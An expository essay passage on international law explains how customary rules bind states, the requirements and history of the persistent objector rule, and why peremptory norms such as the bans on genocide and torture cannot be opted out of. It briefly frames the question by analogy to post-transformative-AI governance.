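# Persistent objectors and peremptory norms: can anyone opt out of the most basic rules?

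## How international law binds states, and what makes a norm peremptory

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that arises from a general practice states accept as law. States and scholars widely accept that a state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting while the rule is forming and continuing to object, but that this *persistent objector* is still bound by *peremptory norms* (in Latin, *jus cogens*), which include the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture. Why does objection exempt a state from an ordinary customary rule but not from a peremptory one? A similar question could arise after transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did). Groups with very different values might agree to divide up resources and authority and each live by their own values. Could they then hold a dissenting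 community to a few minimum rules, as states hold one another to the ban on genocide?

### Treaty and custom

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a customary rule binds states generally, whether or not they helped make it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The usual guide to identifying custom is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes ways to develop it.

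Anyone who claims that a customary rule exists has to prove separately that states generally behave in a certain way and that they do so out of a sense of legal right or duty, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Without that sense, a practice is only a habit. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it. They also refrain from putting those visitors on trial, which they do regard as a legal duty. Opinio juris alone is not enough either, because a conviction about what the law ought to be is not yet law.

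The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal or old. The practice of states with the most at stake counts for more, so nobody could establish a rule about navigation without looking at what coastal states do. Violations do not necessarily invalidate a rule. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ declined to require perfect conformity, and it reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it and then claims an exception. This matters for a prohibition like the one on torture, which governments tend to violate in secret and deny violating in public.

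Prohibitions raise a further problem of proof. The practice behind a ban on genocide consists mostly of states not committing genocide, and abstaining leaves little evidence. The International Law Commission observed that proving rules of this kind is likely to depend on whether states abstain because they believe the law requires it. This belief, known as opinio juris, is harder to observe than state practice.

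Treaties and custom also influence each other. A treaty rule may codify an existing custom, complete an emerging one, or start a practice that later becomes custom. Custom can therefore impose the same duty on a state that refused to sign the treaty.

### Silence, consent and community

Most states say nothing about most emerging rules, so it matters how their silence is interpreted. Suppose some coastal states begin to claim a new right at sea, and a neighbour whose fishing suffers does not object for years. According to the International Law Commission, that silence can count as evidence of opinio juris if two conditions are met. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the practice hurt the silent state's interests. Second, the state must have been able to react, meaning it knew of the practice (or the practice was too public to miss) and had the time and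 means to respond. The ICJ reasoned similarly in the *Fisheries* case (United Kingdom v. Norway, 1951), when it took other states' failure to protest as a sign that they saw nothing unlawful in Norway's practice.

This leads naturally to the idea of *tacit consent*, that a government agrees to a rule if it watches the rule form and does not protest when it easily could. The idea fits *voluntarism*, the view that a state is bound only by law to which it has consented. Voluntarists argue that because sovereign states are equal and have no world legislature above them, a rule's authority must come from the states' own agreement, which they give openly in treaties and through their conduct in custom.

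Custom binds more states than can be said to have accepted it through silence. Silence counts as acceptance only if a state knew of the practice and had a reason to speak, but a customary rule on navigation also binds a landlocked state with no ships, which had little reason to follow the debate. The ILC requires only broad and representative acceptance of a rule, with little or no objection, rather than acceptance by every state. Silence is therefore decent evidence that a rule exists, but the claim that it also amounts to a particular state's consent is separate, and in many cases probably a fiction. A voluntarist can reply that every state has agreed in advance to the way custom forms, and so to whatever rules result. This keeps consent as the basis of custom, but consent of that kind is almost impossible to withhold.

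The rival view holds that custom binds states as the law of their community, regardless of their consent, much as a country's statutes bind citizens who voted for the other side. Its defenders can point to the ICJ's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, which the International Law Commission quoted at the head of its commentary on persistent objectors. The Court wrote that customary rules "must have equal force for all members of the international community", and that no member may exclude itself at will for its own benefit. In the next sentence of the commentary, however, the ILC accepts an exception for persistent objectors.

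Existing law fits awkwardly with both theories of why international law binds states. If custom is the law of a community, it is odd that one state can exempt itself, by persistently objecting, from a rule that binds all the others. It is also odd, if all law rests on consent, that some norms bind every state however persistently it objects.

### Derogation and Article 53

Two states may agree to depart from ordinary rules of international law in their dealings with each other, which lawyers call *derogation*. For example, they can agree that their courts may try each other's officials in cases where custom would grant immunity, and the agreement prevails between them.

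States cannot set aside peremptory norms. Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty that governs how treaties are made and ended, defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole" as one that allows no derogation and that only a later norm of the same character can modify. A treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when it is concluded.

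Courts have rarely applied the article, mainly because states seldom make treaties that require atrocities. The International Law Commission's main text on the subject, *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), includes one near-example. In *Aloeboetoe and Others v. Suriname*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement between the Netherlands and the Saramaka community, in which the Saramaka agreed to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. The court held that the agreement, if it was a treaty at all, was null and void.

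Article 53 defines peremptory norms only for the purposes of the Convention. Governments and courts have since used the definition well outside the law of treaties, which is why the International Law Commission (ILC) adopted it in 2022 as the general definition. At the ILC's *3322nd meeting* (2016), one member remarked that states, by adopting Article 53, had accepted a limit on their will when they make treaties, but that the Convention did not settle which norms are peremptory. This partly supports the voluntarist view, because states did consent to the existence of a category of norms they could not contract out of, though not to every norm that might later be included in it.

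Derogation also differs from persistent objection in that it takes at least two states, which agree on a special rule for their own relations, while a persistent objector acts alone and refuses the general rule towards everyone. Article 53 covers only derogation, but the ILC's 2022 conclusions state that persistent objection has no effect against peremptory norms.

### The two-step test

The International Law Commission (ILC) requires proof of two things to establish that a norm is peremptory. First, it must be a norm of general international law, meaning law with equal force for all members of the international community. Custom is the most common basis for such norms. Treaty provisions and general principles of law may also serve, though the ILC conceded that little practice supports either. Second, states as a whole must accept the norm as one that allows no derogation and that only a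 norm of the same character can modify.

This further acceptance differs from opinio juris, which is the belief that the law forbids, requires or permits some conduct. Opinio juris and practice together establish a norm as custom. For the norm to be peremptory, states must also believe that they have no power to contract out of it. The ILC insisted on evidence of this belief and did not accept a norm's importance as a substitute. It described peremptory norms as protecting the fundamental values of the international community, as universally applicable and as superior to other rules. But it called these characteristics, not criteria, which means they can support a case for peremptory status but cannot replace the required evidence.

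In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a US federal appeals court rejected the claim that a peremptory norm forbids the death penalty. It noted that only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished capital punishment. The court reasoned that abolition was not even a customary norm, so it could not be a peremptory one.

The ICJ's best-known finding on torture is harder to fit to the ILC's test. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) the Court held that the prohibition of torture is part of custom and has become peremptory. It relied on widespread practice and opinio juris, several treaties and UN resolutions, the domestic law of almost all states, and governments' regular denunciations of torture. This is strong evidence that states regard torture as illegal. But the Court did not separately set out evidence that they regard the prohibition as one they cannot contract out of, which the ILC's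 test would require, perhaps because nobody thought the point needed arguing. The omission still suggests that judges may combine the two steps for the gravest norms, and that the ILC's method separates them more clearly than the practice on which it is based.

### Whose agreement it takes

The ILC's 1966 draft, on which Article 53 is based, defined a peremptory norm only as one from which no derogation is permitted. At the Vienna conference of 1968–69, states added the requirement that the international community accept and recognise the norm. Finland, Greece and Spain proposed recognition, and the conference's drafting committee inserted the word "accepted". The committee's chair, Yasseen, explained that the phrase "as a whole" meant a norm could be peremptory without every state accepting it as such, so long as "a very large majority" did.

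The International Law Commission took up that explanation half a century later, and the wording became stricter as the work went on. The draft before it in 2017 made acceptance by "a large majority of States" sufficient. In that year's debate, a member asked for something like Yasseen's "very large majority" and for a clear contrast with the lower threshold for ordinary custom. The 2022 text requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" and specifies that acceptance by all states is not necessary.

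"Representative" means that the acceptance must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. The International Law Commission gave no figure and called the assessment qualitative, rejecting a headcount. That is understandable, since a headcount would let a large bloc of states impose its morality on the rest. If a whole region or legal tradition refused to treat a norm as peremptory, even a large majority would presumably not be representative, though a single state's refusal does not have that effect. Under the qualitative standard, however, nobody can say in advance how many dissenters are too many, or who decides whether a culture has accepted a norm as peremptory.

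Only acceptance by states counts towards making a norm peremptory. Other actors, such as international organisations and campaigning groups, may provide context, but their positions cannot count as acceptance. Canada had suggested including other actors, but the ILC held that current law does not allow it. A group of states also cannot create peremptory norms for its own region, and governments were virtually unanimous on this.

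In the ILC's 1966 debates one member, de Luna, described jus cogens as law that states create "not as individuals but as organs of the international community". This is close to the community view of custom, and it helps explain the majority rule, because an organ of a larger body can be outvoted and still belong to it. The majority rule is a problem for voluntarists, because the consent of nearly every other state does not amount to consent by a state that withheld its own.

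### The eight examples

An annex to the 2022 conclusions contains eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict)
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

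The International Law Commission took these norms from its earlier work, where it had called them peremptory. It kept the old wording and left the list open. It acknowledged that it had not applied its own test to the norms, explaining that a proper list would have required a detailed study of many candidates, which was beyond the scope of a project about method. It also did not try to define what each norm covers. On slavery, for example, its earlier texts refer variously to the slave trade, to slavery, or to both.

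So the annex records what the ILC has thought over several decades. Scholars who draw up their own lists often start from the ILC's 2001 list, so the agreement among published lists is weaker evidence than it looks. The prohibitions of genocide and torture have stronger support than the annex alone would give them, because the ICJ has expressly affirmed that both are peremptory.

### Obligations owed to all states

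Peremptory norms overlap heavily with obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), and writers sometimes treat the two as one idea. They concern different things. Calling a norm peremptory means that states cannot set it aside. Calling an obligation erga omnes means that a state owes it to the international community as a whole, so that any other state has a legal interest in its performance and may complain of a breach. If one country breaks a trade agreement with another, the complaint normally belongs to the injured partner. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, by contrast, the ICJ recognised that all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, and The Gambia could bring its case without having suffered any injury of its own. (The Court's term there was *erga omnes partes*, for obligations owed to all the parties to a treaty.)

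According to the International Law Commission (ILC), every peremptory norm gives rise to obligations erga omnes, but not every obligation erga omnes comes from a peremptory norm. In 2011, for example, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed as erga omnes, and such duties can be erga omnes without being peremptory. The ILC's bar on persistent objectors covers only peremptory norms, so the fact that everyone has an interest in a rule does not mean that nobody can object to it.

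### What the statements of the ILC and the ICJ are worth

The International Law Commission (ILC) cannot legislate. It said in 2018 that its findings carry weight because of its mandate from the UN General Assembly, the thoroughness of its surveys and its regular exchanges with governments. That weight depends on the sources behind a finding, the stage the work has reached and, above all, how states receive it.

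ICJ judgments bind only the parties to the case. For everyone else they are a "subsidiary means" of determining the law, meaning they are strong evidence of what the law is but not a source of it. They are still very influential, because the ICJ is the only international court with general jurisdiction over subject matter, and the General Assembly and the Security Council elect its judges. But the Court has been reluctant to pronounce on peremptory norms, which has left much of the subject to the ILC. The two also rely on each other, so their views are not fully independent. In *Nicaragua* the Court cited the ILC's view that the ban on the use of force is a conspicuous example of jus cogens, and the ILC now cites *Nicaragua* to show the value of its own work.

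The 2022 conclusions have had a mixed reception. The ILC asked the General Assembly to take note of them and commend them to states. In December 2022 the Assembly deferred the matter to a later session, according to the summary of the topic in the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*. Some governments had objected to particular points during the drafting. The United Kingdom and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, denied that any practice supported applying peremptory norms against the Council's resolutions.

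None of this puts the core of the doctrine in much doubt. In *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, the international lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili regarded most of the 2022 conclusions as obvious restatements of the ILC's earlier results, and Article 53 has been treaty law for decades, whatever the Assembly does. It is less certain whether a peremptory norm binds a persistent objector. The text of Article 53 does not settle this, so the ILC's conclusion on it needs support from state practice or from an argument about what peremptory norms are.

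## What a state must do to count as a persistent objector

The standard modern statement of the persistent objector rule is Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission's 2018 text on custom. If a state objects to a customary rule while the rule is still forming, the rule is "not opposable" to that state for as long as it maintains its objection. This means that other states cannot invoke the rule against it. The state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. It must also prove that it did so, because custom is presumed to bind every state.

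James Green gives a similar list in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, which draws on a six-year study of how states use the rule. Green's five criteria are open objection, persistence, consistency, timeliness, and continued objection after the disputed rule has formed. Consistency means that the state never accepts the disputed rule between its objections. The commentary to Conclusion 15 mentions consistency, but the text does not. Green regretted the omission because the ILC's drafting committee had agreed that a state needs both persistence and consistency, and had read "persistently" as covering the two.

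The third paragraph of Conclusion 15 makes the conclusion "without prejudice" to any question about peremptory norms, so it neither grants nor denies an exemption from the ban on torture, for example. In the 2016 draft, this caveat appeared only in the commentary. New Zealand called this inadequate in its comments to the United Nations before the ILC finished the text. It wanted the conclusion itself to reflect the principle that no state can maintain a persistent objection to a peremptory norm. Singapore thought it too early to take a position because the ILC was still working on peremptory norms separately. The ILC moved the caveat into the text of the conclusion but left the question open there.

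### What the objector gains

A successful objection exempts only the objecting state and does not stop the rule from coming into being. The exemption presupposes a rule that binds other states, as Olufemi Elias observed in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law* (1991).

The International Law Commission took its example from the law of the sea. A coastal state has sovereignty over a belt of water called the territorial sea, and states long disagreed about how wide it could be. When a rule allowing up to twelve miles began to emerge, states that preferred three, four or six miles opposed it. They may have hoped to stop the rule altogether, but in any case they were not prepared to have wider seas enforced against them. They eventually dropped their objections as part of a wider bargain on the law of the sea. If one of them had kept up its opposition, its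 neighbour could have enforced a twelve-mile limit against the ships of most countries, but not against the objector's. Turkey claimed this position in 1982, when it told a UN conference that nobody could assert the twelve-mile limit against it.

A state can stop objecting at any time, expressly or through its conduct, and the rule then binds it as it does any other state. Japan opposed the twelve-mile exclusive fishing zones that other Pacific states claimed from the 1960s. It made deliberately ambiguous agreements with them about who could fish where, and later accepted the zones. On Elias's reading, the new rules bound Japan only once it stopped objecting. But Elias also asked whether the rule was still forming when Japan gave in, in which case Japan was never exempt. Many supposed examples of persistent objection have this problem, because nobody records when a customary rule comes into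 force.

If enough states object, there is no general practice accepted as law, so there is no rule and no need for an exemption. Fewer objectors can be enough if they are the states with the most at stake, because many lawyers hold that a custom cannot form against the opposition of the states it specially affects. A government that opposes an emerging rule therefore often argues, without contradiction, both that the rule does not exist and that, if it does, it does not apply to its country.

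Persistent objection also resembles a treaty reservation, a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a provision's effect on itself. But a state can avoid a treaty by not joining it, while a new custom will bind it if it does nothing. A state can also attach a reservation when it joins a treaty decades after the treaty took effect, although it is too late to object to a custom that old.

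A reservation to a treaty provision does not release a state from the same duty under custom. But according to the ILC's 2011 guide on reservations, a state that is already a persistent objector can use one to show that it still objects and to avoid accepting by treaty a rule it refused as custom.

### Objecting in time

A state must object before the practice becomes law, a process lawyers call *crystallisation*. A state that objects later is refusing to follow a rule that already binds it. The International Law Commission said there is "no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". A few scholars would let states withdraw from established customs, and the British lawyer Michael Akehurst would have accepted objections made soon after a rule came into existence. Akehurst's suggestion would ease the difficulty of dating a rule, but most lawyers reject it.

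A government may have to start objecting when there is little state practice and nobody is sure that a rule will form. Green warned that even the most vigilant state may find that it objected too late, and the ILC advises states to object as early as possible. Judge Sørensen, dissenting in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, would have applied a rule on dividing the seabed to West Germany, partly because it had not objected at a decisive stage of the rule's formation.

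New states are at the greatest disadvantage, as Shelly Aviv Yeini pointed out in *The Persistent Objector Doctrine* (2022). Existing custom binds them from the day they come into being, although they never had a chance to object. The many countries that became independent after 1945 inherited custom that other states, including their former rulers, had made.

### Saying so openly

An objection must be unambiguous, and the objecting state must make it known to other states. Doubts that ministers share only among themselves do not count. The objection can otherwise take any form, including a speech, a diplomatic note or a formal statement at a conference.

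A state can object in words alone. Sir Michael Wood, who led the ILC's work on custom, collected the reasons for this in a 2015 UN report. If words were not enough, a state that rejected a ban on nuclear weapons might have to use a nuclear weapon to protect its legal position. States without the military means to back up a protest would also be at a disadvantage.

The ILC's text is less clear on whether a state can object through conduct alone. The commentary allows verbal objection "as opposed to physical action", which one could read as excluding conduct altogether, though Green thought the ILC probably did not mean this. Green found that, in practice, states have not accepted conduct alone as an objection, but have let it strengthen an objection that a government also puts into words. This seems sensible, because a navy that ignores a new limit at sea may be objecting to the rule or merely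 breaking it, and other states cannot tell which until its government explains.

### Repeating the objection

A state must keep objecting both before and after the rule has formed. According to the International Law Commission, it must repeat its objection whenever silence would reasonably suggest that it had given up. It need not respond on every occasion, especially if its position is already well known. David Colson, a legal adviser at the US State Department, suggested that the more isolated a state becomes in its view, the more actively it has to restate that view.

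Several governments disliked this condition. In its comments to the United Nations, the Netherlands stated its "persistent objection" to the requirement and asked where it came from. It argued that the exemption exists because international law rests on consent, so a state that clearly refuses consent while a rule is forming should not have to keep repeating its refusal. In the Dutch view, the state should lose the exemption only if it later supports the rule in words or practice. Israel took much the same view and added that a state's silence should not be taken to mean it has dropped its objection, since the silence may have nothing to do with law.

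If the rule rests entirely on consent, one objection should arguably be enough. Green conceded that consent cannot explain why more is required, and defended persistence on practical grounds. Repeated objection helps show that a state is serious, and lets other states be reasonably certain of its position. Green also valued the duty to keep objecting after a rule has formed because it tends to bring exempt states back under the general law. These are reasons to keep exemptions rare, not to protect consent.

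The ILC kept the requirement but made it slightly less demanding. Its 2016 commentary had said, as an example, that a state should speak up at a conference it attends where other states reaffirm the rule. The United States replied that a government may stay quiet at a conference for political or practical reasons, and that a later statement should have the same effect. The 2018 version omits the example.

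### Early versions of the idea

The term "persistent objector" dates from 1966, when Ian Brownlie used it in a textbook, but writers had proposed something like the exemption long before. In 1721 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek thought a nation could abolish the immunities that custom gave to ambassadors if it announced the change publicly. He considered custom only a presumption about what a nation wanted, so a clear statement to the contrary defeated it, even if every other nation agreed on the rule.

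Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a general custom binds nations because they are considered to have consented to it, unless they have expressly declared that they will stop observing it. In 1788 Georg Friedrich von Martens held that a state could end rights based on simple custom by making a timely declaration, express or tacit.

According to Yeini, Green argued in a 2016 book that these writers did not state the modern rule. None of them required the objector to be persistent or consistent, and Bynkershoek and Vattel did not require it to object in time. Yeini replied that legal doctrines develop, so an eighteenth-century version should be expected to differ. That is a fair explanation for persistence, which could have been added later, but it explains the difference in timing less well. Bynkershoek let a nation leave a rule that already bound it, which a state cannot do today. So he and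 Vattel described a general right to withdraw from custom, which is much broader than the modern rule.

Some scholars also find the idea in nineteenth-century judgments on the slave trade. A clearer statement came in 1903, when a commission hearing German claims against Venezuela had to decide whether a state is responsible for property that revolutionary forces seize. The umpire, Duffield, wrote in the *Fischbach and Friedericy* cases that any nation may dissent from a rule of international law "even though it is accepted by all the other nations".

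Venezuela still lost on this point because it had accepted responsibility for the revolutionaries' acts. Green therefore saw only limited support for the modern rule in the decision. Duffield's sentence, like Bynkershoek's, has no time limit. But the reason Venezuela lost resembles a modern condition, since its earlier acceptance defeated its later claim to be exempt.

### The *Asylum* and *Fisheries* cases

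Most writers trace the modern rule to two ICJ judgments from successive years. The *Asylum* case (Colombia v. Peru, 1950) began when Peru ordered the arrest of Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, an opposition leader, for military rebellion. In January 1949 he took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed the right to decide for itself that the offence was political, which would have obliged Peru to let him leave the country safely. It relied on several treaties and on a regional custom among Latin American states.

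The Court found no such custom because the practice was too inconsistent and political expediency had influenced too much of it. The judges added that even if some Latin American states had such a custom, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had "repudiated it by refraining from ratifying" treaties of 1933 and 1939 that contained the rule.

The *Fisheries* case (United Kingdom v. Norway, 1951) arose after Norway arrested British trawlers in waters it claimed. The dispute was about baselines, the lines along a coast from which a state measures its territorial sea. Britain argued that custom limited baselines across bays to ten miles. The Court answered that this was not a general rule, because some states used the limit and others did not. It added that the limit would "in any event" not apply to Norway, which had always opposed any attempt to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

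In both cases the Court had already decided that the alleged custom did not exist, so it did not need the remark about objection to reach its result. Such a remark, called an *obiter dictum*, can persuade later courts but carries less weight than the reasoning that decided the case.

*Asylum* has further weaknesses as authority. It concerned a regional custom, which binds only states that have accepted it, so Peru did not need to object as long as it had not accepted the rule. The Court also treated Peru's failure to ratify two treaties as a repudiation, but that evidence would probably not meet the modern requirement that an objection be clearly expressed. Wood's report for the United Nations quotes the international lawyer James Crawford's view that simply not ratifying a treaty does not amount to persistent objection.

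*Fisheries* is better evidence, because the alleged rule was general and Norway actively opposed it. The remark was also an alternative answer to Britain's argument, and it would have settled the ten-mile point if the Court had found that the rule existed. But its meaning is disputed. Elias noted that Brownlie thought the Court had in fact treated Norway as a late objector whose position other states had tolerated. A minority of scholars doubt that the persistent objector rule exists at all, and they emphasize how little these two passages decided.

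### Arcadia's crossbows

Britain also told the Court in *Fisheries* that Norway's practice was inconsistent. The judges replied that they need not attach too much importance to the "few uncertainties or contradictions, real or apparent". Yeini distinguishes *general consistency*, under which a state can keep its exemption despite an isolated lapse, from *absolute consistency*, under which a state loses the exemption if it accepts the rule even once while the rule is forming. Later scholars lean strongly towards absolute consistency.

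The ILC's commentary is less strict and requires only that there be no "significant contradictions". Green thought this slightly misleading, because other states have sometimes cited small contradictions against an objector too, and one explicit statement in favour of the rule appears to be enough to end a state's objector status.

Governments search each other's records for lapses in objecting to a rule. In a dispute with Mauritius over the Chagos Archipelago, the United Kingdom argued that it had objected throughout the 1950s and 1960s to treating self-determination as a legal right. Mauritius pointed out that Britain had voted for a General Assembly resolution affirming that right in 1961. The tribunal did not decide the point.

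Yeini uses an invented state, Arcadia, to show how demanding the consistency requirement can become. Arcadia has persistently objected for years to a customary ban on using crossbows in war. Its ambassador to Utopia then remarks in an interview that using crossbows is prohibited. If consistency must be absolute and any official's words count, Arcadia loses its exemption because of that one remark. Some scholars would even hold it against Arcadia if its army merely chose not to use crossbows.

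Yeini thinks that scholars find contradictions too easily, often because they would like the rule to bind everyone, and proposes a narrower test that begins with what exactly the state objects to. Arcadia claims that it is free to use crossbows, not that it has to, so not using them is consistent with its objection. Scholars have mistaken this kind of restraint for contradiction in real cases. Some argued that the United States weakened its objection to the ban on expanding bullets when it declined to buy any. Hong Kong claimed not to be bound by the rule against returning refugees to persecution, and Green counted against it that it had regularly refrained from returning them. Turkey objected to the ban on landmines, and Green counted against it an agreement with Bulgaria to keep mines away from their border.

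Yeini seems right about all three. The Turkish example even suggests that Turkey did not think custom already banned landmines, since a state that did would have had less need of a treaty to ban them along one border. Restraint can still leave other governments unsure whether a state is choosing to hold back or obeying a rule, but the state can resolve the doubt by restating its objection, without doing the thing it claims a right to do. If Arcadia lost its exemption through restraint, it would have a reason to fire crossbows just to keep its legal position, and Yeini's test is meant to avoid such incentives.

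On this view, even a real contradiction should count only if it reflects the state's position. A prime minister who accepted the ban in a speech at the UN would end Arcadia's exemption, but a junior official's opinion would not. In cases between these, Yeini considers the speaker's rank and area of responsibility, whether states normally declare their legal positions in that setting, and whether the statement or decision changes what the state does. A supreme court judgment that stopped the army from using crossbows would therefore matter a great deal.

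Yeini does not decide whether the ambassador's remark undermines Arcadia's objection. The two may not conflict, because a persistent objector can accept that a rule binds other states. They conflict only if the ambassador meant that the ban binds Arcadia too. Even then, Arcadia would probably have a decent case for keeping its exemption, because although an ambassador speaks for the state abroad, governments do not usually set out their views on the law of war in press interviews. The case would be stronger if Arcadia's foreign ministry corrected the remark quickly.

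Legislation leaves less room for argument, because governments usually pass laws deliberately. Mauritania had long refused to criminalise female genital mutilation, and some observers regarded it as a persistent objector to the emerging ban on the practice. In 2005 it adopted an ordinance making the practice a crime, which ended any claim it had to an exemption.

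## Whether the rule exists, and whether it protects consent

The conditions for persistent objection are so demanding that some lawyers doubt whether the rule exists outside textbooks. Anthony D'Amato, an American scholar, wrote in 2014 that no state had ever invoked it. Maurice Mendelson, however, had written in 1998 that there was "quite a wealth of state practice" behind the rule, and that other scholars had not looked hard enough. Green spent six years looking and found that states claim the exemption, and other states recognise it, often enough to show that the rule exists. States have claimed it more often in this century than before, but the total is still small.

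### The record of claims

D'Amato's version is easy to refute. In 2005 Vietnamese nationals were suing US companies in New York over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces had sprayed during the Vietnam War. The US government told the court that custom had not prohibited chemical herbicides at the time, and that even if it had, America's "persistent and consistent public pronouncements" to the contrary made it a persistent objector. The government made a similar argument in a 2006 letter to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had published a study of the customary law of war. It rejected a rule on environmental damage in war, again arguing mainly that no such rule had formed. Patrick Dumberry's *Incoherent and Ineffective* (2010) cited both claims.

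These examples show that a government thought the exemption was available, but not that the exemption works, because in both cases the claim was a fallback.

The more careful sceptics focus on this weakness. In 1985 the American scholar Ted Stein could find no author who gave any example of a state claiming or granting the exemption, apart from *Asylum* and *Fisheries*. Jonathan Charney pointed out in the same year that nobody had cited a case in which an objector kept its exemption after the rule it opposed became well accepted. Several supporters of the persistent objector rule concede this. Some reply that political pressure wears objectors down, and that a legal right does not disappear because it is hard to keep. That is a fair answer, but it only explains the lack of successful objectors and gives no evidence that the exemption exists.

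Sceptics also cite disputes in which objection seems to have failed. Western states long insisted that a government that takes over foreign-owned property must pay "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, a standard known as the Hull formula after the US Secretary of State who put it forward in 1938. Other states developed less generous standards, and Charney concluded that the persistent objector rule had not protected Western states from them. Elias replied that states had never agreed on a standard to replace the Hull formula, so there was no new rule to be exempt from.

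Elias treated the tuna dispute the same way. The United States rejected coastal states' claims over migratory tuna and imposed embargoes when they enforced those claims against American boats. In 1987 it signed a treaty with twelve Pacific island states that opened ten million square miles to American tuna boats. Elias argued that either the law was unsettled or dissent had benefited the United States.

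The dispute over deep seabed mining is the example most often mentioned on the other side. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed such mining under an international regime. The United States and several other industrial states stayed outside the regime and passed their own mining laws. Brownlie suggested that these states might count as persistent objectors. But Churchill and Lowe, specialists in the law of the sea, thought the ICJ would probably have found that the national laws were inconsistent with the international declarations on the seabed, but that the declarations did not legally prevent those states from passing them. If so, the dissenting states did not need an exemption as persistent objectors.

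Elias's replies therefore remove most of the supposed failures without adding a clear success. The better evidence for the rule is that governments accept it. Green found that no state had expressed concern to the ILC about including the rule in its work on custom, and that some had endorsed it. Switzerland affirmed the idea but noted that it had never used it. Acceptance without practice would not normally prove a rule of custom. But the practice behind a rule about exemptions consists of states' claims to be exempt and other states' reactions, and there are some examples of both. The rule probably exists, though the evidence for it is thinner than its place in the textbooks suggests.

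### A divided Commission

The ILC's members were more skeptical of the rule than governments were. According to Green, a substantial minority of members in the 2015 and 2016 debates either doubted that it existed or thought that too little practice supported it.

The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3254th meeting* (2015) shows members disagreeing about the rule. Gómez Robledo shared the doubts of his colleagues Caflisch and Forteau about the persistent objector "theory", as the record calls it. He questioned whether a state could exempt itself indefinitely from obligations owed to the whole international community just by objecting persistently and clearly. Huang, the Chinese member, thought the rule a useful compromise because it protected a country from rules that the majority made against its wishes, while preventing a single objector from blocking an emerging rule.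 He conceded that states had seldom invoked it but expected it to matter more in future. Kolodkin, from Russia, regarded persistent objectors as a reality that the Commission had to cover.

Some members had a narrower complaint, that persistent objection fell outside a project about identifying customary rules because it concerns whom a rule binds once it exists. Wood, who led the project, answered that judges identifying a rule may well face a state that claims to be exempt from it, and would want guidance. His argument prevailed, and in 2015 the chair of the drafting committee reported to the International Law Commission that there was a "preponderance in favour" of including a conclusion on the subject.

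In 2016 ILC members were still arguing about whether to call persistent objection a rule, and some preferred "doctrine" or "concept". The ILC settled on the title "Persistent objector" for Conclusion 15, although its commentary repeatedly uses the phrase "persistent objector rule". The commentary also describes the rule as "quite frequently invoked and recognized", which Green, who supports the rule, thought went slightly too far.

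### The argument from consent

The usual justification for the rule is that states are bound only by law to which they have consented, and that a state withholds its consent to a new custom by objecting while the custom forms. If so, the custom cannot bind a state that objected in time. Brownlie explained the rule this way in 1966, and the French jurist Prosper Weil called it the "acid test" of custom's voluntarist nature. In *Siderman de Blake v. Argentina* (1992), a US federal appeals court compared a persistent objector to a state that has not joined a treaty.

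New states are the clearest problem for the first premise. Britain told the ICJ in the *Fisheries* case that a new state "has no option" but to adhere to generally accepted custom. A chamber of the Court held in a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali that the customary principle preserving colonial boundaries applies to a new state immediately.

Many of the states that became independent in the late 1950s and early 1960s refused to accept that existing custom bound them. Bradley and Gulati, in *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010), argue that the issue was never really settled, and that states dealt with it case by case and through treaties. Most lawyers nevertheless hold that existing custom binds new states, and a voluntarist has to explain how it can do so without their consent.

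The voluntarist can say that a new state accepts existing law when it joins the community of states, but a people seeking independence has no realistic way to refuse those terms. And if joining amounts to consent to every existing custom, it could equally amount to consent to the process that makes new ones, in which case a later objection should make no difference. That process may include an exemption for persistent objectors, but then the exemption comes from the process states happen to have, and they could have consented to a process without it.

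Charney argued that consent cannot explain why custom binds a state that existed while the rule was forming but disagreed in silence, or objected only after the rule had formed. Voluntarists can partly answer that a state that accepted a rule may have to stand by its acceptance, as people have to keep promises they regret. But this doesn't apply to a state that never accepted the rule and merely failed to protest. For that state, voluntarists have to treat silence as consent, even though it often isn't.

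Charney then argued that the persistent objector rule is either unnecessary or mistaken. It is unnecessary if custom rests on consent, because dissenters are then free whether or not they object persistently. It is mistaken if custom does not rest on consent, because custom then binds dissenters however persistent they are. Elias thought this choice too stark. Few writers who reject consent as the basis of custom would let a majority impose whatever it liked, and few who defend consent accept everything that follows from it.

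Charney himself argued that states are bound because of their "societal context". Elias suspected that this often amounted to consent, since the context consists largely of who agrees, who dissents and how much influence each has. Elias's reply leaves room for the persistent objector rule but gives up the simple argument from consent, because on this view a state's dissent is one of several considerations and can be outweighed.

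### Equal force for all

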